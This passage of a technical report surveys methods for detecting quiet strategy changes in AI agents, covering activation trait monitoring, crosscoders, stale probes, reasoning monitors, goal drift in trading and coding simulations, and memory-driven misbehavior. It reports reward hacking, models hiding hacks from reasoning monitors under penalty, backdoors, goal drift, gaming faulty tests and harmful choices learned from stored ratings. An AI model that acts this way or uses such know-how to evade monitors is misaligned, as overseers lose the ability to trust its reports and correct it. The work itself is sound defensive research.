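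This ranking suits its purpose of helping people identify the better agent, but it could hide a quiet change. Two strategies that pursue the same objective equally well may lead to states of equal value, so the difference between them would rank near the bottom. An operator looking for new strategies should probably rank disagreements by differences in how the two versions behaved along the way, such as which files they changed or how often they consulted the user, and have a person read the top of the list.

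The states found this way can join a permanent set for probing later versions, but only if they stay out of the training data. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices in 48 situations. AgentProv could no longer tell the two apart in those situations, but it still could in 12 that the small model had not seen. If an operator sends probing states through the live product, a system that learns from live sessions could accidentally train on them, and its fingerprint could then stay the same while its behavior elsewhere changed.

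## Reading internal activity and written reasoning

Fingerprints and test questions record only what a system does. An operator with access to the weights can also measure activity inside the network, which sometimes reveals a change that the answers don't. In Kaplan's work, for example, the internal readings changed while the model's answers stayed aligned. If the model reasons in writing before it acts, the operator can also read that reasoning, although training can make it less informative.

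### Movement along a trait direction

For each token that a language model processes, every layer of the network produces a list of activations, usually several thousand numbers long. Such a list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A trait direction runs from the average point without a trait to the average point with it:

d = (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / |h̄₊ − h̄₋|

Here h̄₊ is the mean of the activations when the model shows the trait, and h̄₋ is the mean when it doesn't. Dividing by the distance between them gives d a length of 1. To measure a checkpoint, the operator runs a fixed set of neutral prompts through it, averages the activations into a single point h̄, and multiplies that point by the direction:

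reading = h̄ · d

drift = reading of the new checkpoint − reading of the baseline

Suppose a network has only two activations. Their mean is (4, 5) with the trait and (1, 1) without it. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d = (3, 4) / 5 = (0.6, 0.8). If the baseline's mean on neutral prompts is (2, 1), its reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

| Version | Mean activations | Reading | Drift | Distance moved |
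|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Update A | (2.6, 1.8) | 3.0 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| Update B | (6, −2) | 2.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Update C | (5, 0) | 3.0 | +1.0 | 3.2 |

Update A moves the activations straight along the trait direction, (0.6, 0.8). Update B moves them five times as far, by (4, −3), but at right angles to the trait direction, so the reading doesn't change (0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0). Update C has the same drift along the trait direction as A, although most of its movement is in another direction.

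Most possible changes to a real model's activations are nearly at right angles to the direction used to measure a trait. If a layer has 4,096 activations, a change of length 1 in a random direction typically moves the trait reading by only about 1/√4096, or 0.016. This helps an operator monitoring for power-seeking avoid alarms when the model's spelling improves, but it also means that a steady reading is very weak evidence that the model hasn't changed in other ways.

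### Trait readings during fine-tuning

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a well-known version of this method in 2025, using directions they called *persona vectors* to monitor, predict and reduce changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. Some evidence suggests that these directions help to produce behavior and don't just accompany it. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found a persona vector for sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B and translated it into the activation space of another model, Qwen3-8B. Adding the translated vector to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way as Llama.

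In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether such readings can identify harmful checkpoints. They used seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts calling for it and five calling for its opposite, and combined each prompt with 30 questions, so each mean came from 150 activations. They calculated the directions once, on the original model, and measured later checkpoints with 115 neutral prompts.

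The activations came from the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Reading them there requires no scorer and avoids noise from the random choice of words in an answer. But it can't show what an agent does 20 steps into a task.

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma) with LoRA, on 1,000 examples per run. They calibrated the monitor on four kinds of training data: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful requests, and school mathematics. For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict how often a checkpoint would give misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, using the seven drifts as inputs. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if this rate was above 6%.

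They then tested the monitors on checkpoints trained on data new to the monitors: risky financial advice, subtly false professional advice, and sequences of numbers with negative associations. The monitors missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones, an accuracy of 98.1%. Nghiem and colleagues used other measurements for the same task.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
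|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along one persona vector, for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Distance the activations moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the weight change, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Size of the weight change, one total | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Training loss, the number a developer normally watches during fine-tuning, missed nearly half of the dangerous checkpoints. The persona vector missed few but raised many false alarms. For a system with 34 harmless versions a week, it would raise almost nine false alarms a week, compared with about two every three weeks for the seven traits. The comparison is a little unfair to persona vectors, since Chen and colleagues' method can produce several and this test used only one.

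The 98.1% figure probably overstates the monitor's performance somewhat. The random forest was the most accurate of three prediction methods on the test data. Of the other two, one flagged 11.6% of safe checkpoints and the other, a simple linear method, missed 16.6% of dangerous ones. The only test runs that stayed safe throughout used number sequences, which look nothing like written advice, so the monitor might have been responding partly to the kind of text.

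In a further experiment, Nghiem and colleagues trained each model once on dangerous answers to prompts about extreme sports and once on harmless answers to the same prompts. Training on harmless answers still moved the activations a long way. In Llama, it moved them 72% as far as training on dangerous answers did. But the monitors missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones, so they were responding to more than the topic or the amount of movement.

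The internal signal rarely came first. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised its alarm before the answers crossed the 6% threshold in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in 4. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Checkpoints were 10 steps apart, so the test could not measure leads shorter than that within a run. All five false alarms were on runs that later became dangerous, which suggests that at least some were early warnings. Still, the monitor's main benefit is that it saves resources, because an operator can take the readings at every checkpoint and run the more demanding behavioral tests only when the readings look suspicious.

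All these runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether the same pattern holds for reinforcement learning, the method that produced Composer's unwanted strategies.

### Comparing two checkpoints without choosing a trait

The simplest way to look for an unexpected change is to run the same prompts through both checkpoints and subtract one set of mean activations from the other. This would catch update B in the two-dimensional example. But the table above shows that the distance moved was a poor guide to danger, because harmless training can also move the activations far. The distance may also stop growing early. When Nghiem and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the drift along their seven traits reached its full size within 10 steps, so after that its size didn't indicate how far the harmful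 training had gone.

The direction of the difference is more informative than its length. In one test, Nghiem and colleagues found the seven directions that accounted for most of the movement across training runs, without using any preselected traits. A linear monitor based on these directions missed 18% of dangerous checkpoints. Monitors that used more flexible prediction methods missed 49 to 59%, apparently because they overfit the calibration data.

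A *crosscoder* tries to turn the differences into something a person can read. It learns a large dictionary of *features*, each meant to represent one concept, and uses a few of them at a time to rebuild the activations of both models:

activations of A ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ

activations of B ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current text, and dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are the directions that represent it in each model. If a concept exists only in model A, its direction in model B should have a length close to zero. The usual test is therefore

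share of A = |dᵢᴬ| / (|dᵢᴬ| + |dᵢᴮ|)

A feature with a share of 0.5 belongs equally to both models, and one with a share of 1 belongs only to model A. People then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly to work out what it represents. They can also add the feature's direction to a model's activations to see how the model's behavior changes.

Jiralerspong and Bricken applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 features most specific to Llama averaged a share of only 0.89. Training rewards features that help reconstruct both models' activations, so the method tends to miss concepts that only one model has. To correct for this, they reserved some features for each model and fixed those features' directions in the other model at zero. The modified crosscoder found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama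 for American exceptionalism. Strengthening or suppressing the Qwen feature changed whether the model censored its answers on sensitive topics. The ordinary crosscoder found only one, less distinct version of the Qwen feature.

On artificial data where the right answer was known, the modification recovered more of the concepts that belonged to one model, but it usually also mislabeled more features as exclusive when they represented shared concepts or nothing at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than following a false lead. Whether it is acceptable depends on how many leads people have time to check. Their dictionary had 131,072 features, so reserving even 5% of them leaves about 6,500 to investigate.

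*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways an old concept can look new. First, some crosscoders use a penalty to limit how many features are active at once, and this penalty can shrink a feature's direction in the old model to zero even though the old model uses it. Second, a crosscoder can represent the same concept with one feature in the new model and a combination of others in the old one. For example, the old model might have separate features for refusing and for being polite, while the new model has a single feature for polite refusal. That feature would seem to belong only to the new model, although both models refuse politely.

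Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that comparing models in this way could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update before release, but they didn't test this. The models they compared came from different companies and differed in obvious ways, whereas successive checkpoints of one product may be nearly identical. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, which is closer to comparing successive checkpoints. Jiralerspong and Bricken say Anthropic has already compared model versions to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of evaluations during training.

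An operator can also compare the weights directly, without running any prompts. The total size of the change is a poor measure, as the table above shows, partly because a higher learning rate makes even a harmless update larger. Nghiem and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each combination of model and training data, which may have made their weight measurements less comparable.

Asking which parts of the network changed seems more useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. A neuron in these models adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how active it is, to the model's internal state, so its effect is fairly easy to interpret. Researchers had deliberately given the fine-tuned models hidden behaviors, such as backdoors, which appear only when a trigger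 is present. The neurons helped an auditor find these behaviors, including backdoors that test questions would miss if they didn't include the trigger. However, each of these models had a planted behavior to find, and an ordinary product update may contain hundreds of small changes with no single explanation.

Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. Kaplan cites a similar finding by Galichin and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features. This is a problem for any search for new concepts. Composer, for example, could already ask questions and recognize risky edits before it learned to ask questions to avoid making those edits. A crosscoder gives each feature a single strength shared by both models, so it isn't well suited to showing that the new version uses an old feature in more situations.

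### Why a strategy may have no direction of its own

A strategy links situations to actions, so a new strategy can shift activations one way along a direction in some situations and the opposite way in others, leaving the average unchanged. Suppose an operator tests an agent on prompts that are 80% routine edits and 20% risky ones, and measures its activations along a direction associated with asking questions. An update moves the activations by +1 along this direction for risky edits and by −0.25 for routine ones. The agent now asks more questions about risky edits and fewer about routine ones, but the average drift is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.

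The operator could solve this by calculating the drift separately for each kind of request, as it would with live traffic, but it would still need to know which kinds to separate. A strategy that unfolds over many steps, such as agreeing to a task and then gradually doing less of it, might not show up consistently at any one token.

Even broad traits don't always match a single feature. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the sycophancy vector with every feature in their dictionary, the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.38, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Someone reading the features one at a time might have missed sycophancy.

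Nghiem and colleagues also found that one main direction accounted for 78.6% of the variation in drift across training runs, but a monitor that used it alone missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints. Two Llama runs had moved almost equally far along this direction, yet one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. All seven readings together distinguished the two runs. The best combination of three traits also differed by model, and the combinations for the four models had no trait in common.

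### When a probe goes stale

A *probe* is a fixed calculation that turns a model's activations into a score or a classification, such as a trait direction with an alarm threshold. It can become unreliable when training changes the model.

A probe can become less accurate as the model is updated, because the model may begin to represent the trait in a different direction. If the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the old probe registers only 60% of a movement along the new one. Small updates can add up to a large error. If each update turned the direction by one degree the same way, a probe would register 83% of such a movement after 34 updates, or a week, and none of it after 90. This is close to a worst case, since real updates probably wouldn't all turn the direction the same way.

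Another reason is that the threshold may no longer fit, even if the direction does. Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors calibrated on LoRA training to versions of the same models trained by updating all the weights. The monitors still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, but they missed more than 21% of the dangerous ones because the old threshold was wrong. A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After recalibration on that model's data, it missed 16.4%.

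To recalibrate a probe, an operator can first run the original pairs of prompts through the new checkpoint, recalculate the direction, and compare it with the old one. If the two directions are close, adjusting the threshold may be enough. That adjustment requires fresh behavioral tests on several checkpoints, including some from harmless updates, to establish which readings go with which behavior. If the directions are not close, the operator should remeasure the old checkpoints with the new direction so that old and new readings can be compared.

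Recalibration needs examples of bad behavior, which may be the hardest requirement for an operator to meet. When Nghiem and colleagues left all the harmful-advice data out of calibration, the monitors missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, the last remaining set that had made every model dangerous, the monitors missed 68%. An operator whose past updates were all harmless would have to train some bad versions on purpose, and those versions might not resemble the next unwanted strategy.

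Recalibration also did not work well when the model was already misaligned at the start. A baseline taken after a quiet change can therefore hide the change and also make the monitor unreliable.

### Written reasoning as evidence

An AI monitor can also look for signs of a new strategy in the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a more capable model, o3-mini, as it worked on coding tasks. Monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective at catching reward hacking than checking only o3-mini's actions and answers.

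Written reasoning can also reveal a problem that doesn't appear in the final answer. Kaplan reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues found that 40 to 80% of their reward-hacking model's misaligned responses had misaligned reasoning but an aligned answer. A test that scored only the answers would have missed these responses.

A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of why it acted. Kaplan describes an experiment in which Chua and colleagues trained a Qwen model on subtly harmful medical advice with its reasoning switched off. When they switched reasoning back on, the model still gave some misaligned answers, often after a harmless-sounding justification that a monitor failed to flag. When Baker and colleagues penalized a model during training each time a monitor found signs of misbehavior in its reasoning, the model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked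 innocent.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google later found the same effect in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

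If the 26% increase fairly reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model discussed openly fell by only about 10%, from 89 to 80. The use of telltale words fell much more than that, which suggests that the model had also started to use fewer of them when it did discuss a hack. An operator who counted those words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

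Suppose a solution earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 0.5 for any mention of a shortcut. An honest attempt with a 40% chance of success earns 0.4 points on average, a disclosed shortcut earns 0.5, and an undisclosed one earns 1. Training then favors the undisclosed shortcut over both alternatives, just as Composer's reward favored a broken tool call over a likely failure.

In a similar Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

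A product that learns from its users could create similar pressure without any explicit penalty. If users can read an agent's reasoning and react badly when it mentions a shortcut, their reactions could teach the agent not to mention shortcuts. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the reasoning out of the reward calculation and hiding it from users whose feedback is used for training. The operator can also check a sample of actions for shortcuts without relying on the reasoning, then track the share of those shortcuts that the agent mentions. A fall in that share is a warning that the agent may be leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning, even if a drop in total mentions looks like an improvement.

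### Anthropic's monitors

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It lists pursuing an unsanctioned strategy among the things monitoring should catch. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic has become more concerned that reading outputs and reasoning will work less well as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

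*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to translate activations into text. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its reasoning.

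The descriptions look like ordinary explanations, so they are easy to trust too much. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth, so a description can contain plausible details that are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their audit findings with other methods. An operator could compare descriptions of two checkpoints on the same prompts, but would have to check that the translator still worked after each update because, like any other probe, it can become inaccurate as the model changes.

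In a statement published on December 3, 2026, Lindsey shifted the team's focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but easier to translate its internal activity into text. Tools that do this now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. An alarm from one of these monitors can therefore justify investigating a new checkpoint, but a lack of alarms is not enough to approve it.

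## Systems that change through their context or memory

The methods in the last few sections mostly compare one checkpoint with another. But an agent can also pick up a new strategy from its context while its checkpoint stays the same. During a long session, the context fills with the agent's own earlier actions, and test results and user ratings may be added mid-task. The context may also include a transcript that another model began or notes that the agent saved a month earlier.

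A fingerprint can miss such a change because the agent's behavior, π(a | s, c), depends on both the current request s and the rest of the context c. An operator who takes a fingerprint in a fresh session measures π(a | s, c₀), where c₀ contains only the standard instructions. If the weights haven't changed, this result won't change either, apart from rounding noise.

Suppose a support agent offers unrequested refunds in 1% of complaints in a fresh session, but in 30% once it has loaded its notes. A fresh-session fingerprint would show 1% in both March and June. Those results would be correct for the agent without notes, but customers only deal with the agent after it has loaded them. Trait readings have the same problem if the operator takes them only on short, neutral prompts.

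### Goal drift in a trading simulation

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away over time from the objective in its instructions. Researchers measure it by what the agent does, so the term doesn't imply anything about what the agent wants.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a stock-trading simulation to study goal drift. A language model manages a fictional firm's portfolio, and its system prompt gives it one goal, such as maximizing profit or minimizing carbon emissions. Each stock serves one of these goals at the expense of the other, so every purchase shows which goal the agent is pursuing. In some trials, news articles and emails from stakeholders argue for the other goal, though they never order the agent to change. The drift score measures how much less the agent pursues its assigned goal than the same model does without this pressure. If the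 agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that serve that goal when there is no pressure, and 60% when there is, the score is 0.2.

All four models tested, all from 2024, drifted to some extent. Telling them firmly that they had only one goal reduced the drift considerably. In a harder trial, the agent had instructions to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 such runs, some with profit phases of over 90,000 tokens.

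The agents were more likely to keep old stocks that no longer suited the goal than to buy unsuitable new ones. An operator who reviewed only new trades would therefore have missed much of the drift.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause. When they replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so the distance from the original instructions didn't explain it. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift rose with the number of random replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behavior, but doesn't establish it. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and an agent that copied random text couldn't trade at all, which also counted as drift.

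### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation on newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and the standard and reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept GPT-4o mini for comparison and used a simpler score:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned budget − misaligned budget) / total budget

Suppose an agent has $100 million, with $70 million in stocks that suit its goal, $20 million in stocks that don't, and $10 million uninvested. Its drift score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (70 − 20)/100 = 0.25, which equals the misaligned share plus half the uninvested share. The score uses current holdings, so an agent that corrects itself can bring it back to zero.

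Under direct pressure toward the other goal, every model except GPT-4o mini showed little or no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then gave each model the transcript of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had the model continue that run for 10 more quarters under the same pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the goal in the system prompt.

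The new model takes over the portfolio as well as the transcript, so its score is high at the handover whatever it does. Whether the score then falls is more informative. In a related trial, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary emissions goal for 32 quarters, then continued for another 10, when it should have returned to seeking profit. When newer models took over, most put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the old environmental ones. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within 10 quarters.

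The researchers gave every model in the pressure trial the same transcript to continue from, chosen because it showed drift. The trial therefore shows that drift can pass from one model to another, but not how often this would happen in an ordinary handover. The result still matters to an operator who upgrades a model partway through a long project, because the better model may continue the worse one's strategy. Unclear instructions also caused some of the drift. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the agent had to use its entire budget, including the stocks it already held.

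Changing the instructions may not fix the problem either. In a *goal-reversal* test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and the researchers then edited the system prompt to make emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude model consistently kept pursuing profit, although the reasoning version of Claude usually switched.

A short test of obedience to the system prompt is not a substitute for a long test of drift. Menon and colleagues set profit as the goal in the system prompt, then sent a user message that asked for lower emissions. Both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in all their runs, which fits their resistance to drift. But Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, despite inheriting drift in several trials. The Gemini models usually followed the user, yet they had switched goals reliably in the reversal test. The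 test covered too few models to rule out a modest link between obedience to the system prompt and resistance to drift.

The pattern was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages from administrators and deaths among critical patients pushed it to treat the sickest first. The researchers measured drift as the share of all patient pairs in the wrong order. When models took over a drifting transcript under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable lasting drift. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which may explain the difference. A low score here means only that the agent followed its instructions, and many people would prefer an agent that drifted.

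A model that is steady in one setting may not be in another. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule in the project's instructions. When the rule favored speed over security and the code comments contained arguments for security, GPT-5-mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly broke it. A check of only the first few tasks would have missed GPT-5-mini's change.

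Newer models have replaced all of these, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the trading simulation with the newer models. The closest later evidence, from September 2026, is about a milder change in how models talk about themselves after long coding sessions.

### Feedback that arrives during use

An agent can also change its strategy in response to feedback within a task. Suppose a coding agent writes a correct program, but one of the 20 tests is wrong, so the program passes only 19. The agent reads the failure message and alters the program until it passes all 20. This raises the score from 95% to 100% but makes the program incorrect.

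Researchers call this *in-context reward hacking*. Pan and colleagues described it in 2024 as a feedback loop in which a language model improves its score while making side effects worse. It resembles what happened to Composer, except that no training takes place.

The problem persists in models newer than those of 2024. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test cases that they could not edit, so the right response was to leave a correct program unchanged. Even recent models often changed the program instead. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced this behavior but didn't eliminate it. An operator can look for it by scoring an agent's first and last attempts at each task on a measure the agent gets no feedback about, such as hidden tests. If the visible score rises with each attempt and the hidden score falls, the agent is probably learning the wrong thing from the feedback.

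If the agent stores the feedback, the effect can spread to later tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* gave seven models records of past cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, along with the ratings those cases had received. In over 60% of cases, several leading models then chose an action that had earned high ratings but harmed the user or the company. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Without the records, no model chose a harmful action. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the results show that misleading records can cause harmful choices but don't measure how common this is. Telling the agents to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

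In the same paper's refund simulation, the researchers gave the agent 10 test requests after every 10 customers. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. The logs from rounds 50 to 60 included a conversation in which the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The cause was easy to find because regular testing had narrowed the search to 10 conversations.

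Other agents change much sooner. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested household agents after every 20 steps of learning from harmless tasks. They became easier to misuse almost immediately and did not recover. Operators should therefore start testing with the first stored notes, and should probably schedule tests by the number of notes added rather than by date.

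### Lessons that agents write for themselves

Many agents store general lessons as well as past cases. In *memory-based learning*, an agent writes notes after each task and reads the relevant ones before later tasks. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, August 2026) re-examined two such methods on web-browsing tasks. Agent Workflow Memory saves step-by-step procedures from successful attempts. ReasoningBank saves more general advice from both successes and failures. The researchers ran each experiment three times, mostly with GPT-5-mini.

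Identical agents ended up with different success rates. On 180 tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing code, the best and worst runs without memory were 4.4 percentage points apart. With ReasoningBank, the gap was 7.8 points. Across both memory methods and 12 groups of tasks, memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because three runs give only a rough estimate of variation and each no-memory result was used in two comparisons. The effect is still plausible, since a lucky or unlucky early result changes the agent's notes, which then affect later tasks.

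The order of tasks also mattered. The main benchmark's usual order happens to run roughly from easy to hard. In that order, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the success rate fell 4.5 points below that of an agent with no memory. Real customers don't sort their requests by difficulty, so the shuffled result is probably closer to what an operator would see.

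Variation between agents makes it harder to choose a baseline. If two agents with the same weights and tasks can differ by several points, a similar gap between this month's agent and last month's may be due to chance. An operator can measure the normal range by starting several agents with empty memories and giving them the same tasks in different orders. This takes several times as many runs as a single baseline, but without it the operator is mostly guessing where to set the alarm threshold.

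The researchers also found a new strategy described in plain words in the agents' notes. In some tasks, the agent had to use a map website to find the distance between two places. When the site didn't load in time, the agent estimated the distance with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The estimate was sometimes close enough to count as correct, and the agent saved the method as a lesson. In later tasks, the agent retrieved the note, used the shortcut and wrote more notes about it. The earlier the shortcut first appeared in a run, the more often the agent used it later.

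A site outage had therefore produced a lasting change in strategy. The success rate would have been a poor way to detect the change, because the shortcut sometimes worked. Other notes contained instructions to use programming interfaces that the agent couldn't use, or to wait for confirmation from a user who wasn't there. Giving the note-writing step more information about the tasks and the environment recovered only 31% of the performance lost in shuffled orders.

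### Asking questions in a copy of the session

The most direct way to test an agent in the middle of a session is to copy the session, ask a test question there and discard the copy. A question in the original session would become part of the agent's context and could change its later behavior.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this method on recordings of 57 long sessions, mostly coding work, donated by 29 people. They saved the context at several points in each session. For each test question, they started a separate copy from the saved context, recorded the answer and threw the copy away. They then asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and structure, to separate the effect of the session's content from that of a long prompt.

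The questions were about the model itself, such as which programming language it liked best. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh session but answer Python after hours of coding. A scorer rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual style of an AI assistant, and drift was the score after filler minus the score after the real session. Of 23 models compared on one session, 17 drifted by at least 0.3. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01. Answers to factual control questions, such as 7 times 8, showed almost no drift.

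The drift was usually present at the first measurement and did not grow. It also persisted after *compaction*, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary. Across 169 compactions, drift changed by an average of −0.03, so an operator can't assume that summarizing a session resets the agent.

These results show that the copying method works, but they show little about strategy. A model that names a favorite language may still do exactly the same work. Five scorers ranked the models similarly but disagreed about whether one model had drifted on average. In the 23-model comparison, every model continued a transcript from a Claude session, so for most of them the test measured inherited behavior.

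An operator can test the agent's strategy by giving the copy a realistic request, such as a risky edit, and recording what it does. The operator can also ask the copy what its goal is. Arike and colleagues asked each model this at the end of its trading run, and the models that had drifted most were the most likely to state the wrong goal. But a stated goal is weaker evidence than an action, especially if the model may recognize the question as a test.

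Each copy should receive only one question. In Ding and colleagues' tests, inserting a short, unrelated exchange before the question raised the average score from 1.54 to between 1.90 and 2.16. Earlier questions in the same copy could hide drift in the same way.

The method is affordable for conversations. In one experiment, 300 scored answers cost $17.58, or about 6 cents each. At that rate, asking five questions three times each, both in the session and after filler, would cost about $1.80. Questioning full copies of a 100,000-token session would cost more, because 30 separate questions would require the model to read 3 million tokens unless the provider lets the copies share that processing.

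Agents that act on the world are harder to copy. According to *Planarian* (2026), a consistent copy must include local files, running processes and the state of any remote services the agent has affected. Otherwise a test request in the copy could delete a real file or send a real email. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds an earlier state from recorded responses, without calling the model or its tools again. It also lists every difference between the copy and the original. Reusing recorded responses saves money, but only if the operator adopted such a system before the session began.

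### Giving a fresh instance the same state

When a model gives two different answers in the same long session, the difference alone doesn't show whether the history caused it. To check, an operator can give a fresh instance of the model the same current state without the transcript. That state is the instructions, prices and portfolio for the trading agent, or the files and the next request for a coding agent. The operator then samples the next action several times from the fresh instance and from a copy of the running session, and compares the two sets.

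Suppose the fresh instance edits the file in 17 of 20 trials and the copy does so in 5. The distance W, which the fingerprint section used to compare two versions of a policy, is then 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. Both instances have the same weights and files, so the difference must come from the history.

Some of that history may still be useful. For example, the user might have said an hour ago not to touch that file. Ding and colleagues found that agents chose the details of their next tool call more accurately when they could see the real history of the same task. The fresh instance therefore needs every instruction and fact the user supplied during the session. A person or a separate model should collect these from the log, because a summary by the running agent could pass on its new strategy.

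This check takes little compute because the fresh instance reads a short prompt, but preparing the state takes work. It also misses any habit that comes from the state itself. If comments in the code lead the agent to ignore a rule, the fresh instance will read the same comments and may ignore the rule too.

Nobody seems to have tested this as a routine monitoring method. The closest experiment is the baseline run in the trading simulation, but that agent built its own portfolio from nothing. Giving a fresh instance the same portfolio could have shown whether the portfolio or the inherited transcript kept the agent in Menon and colleagues' results from selling the old stocks.

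### Comparing versions of the memory

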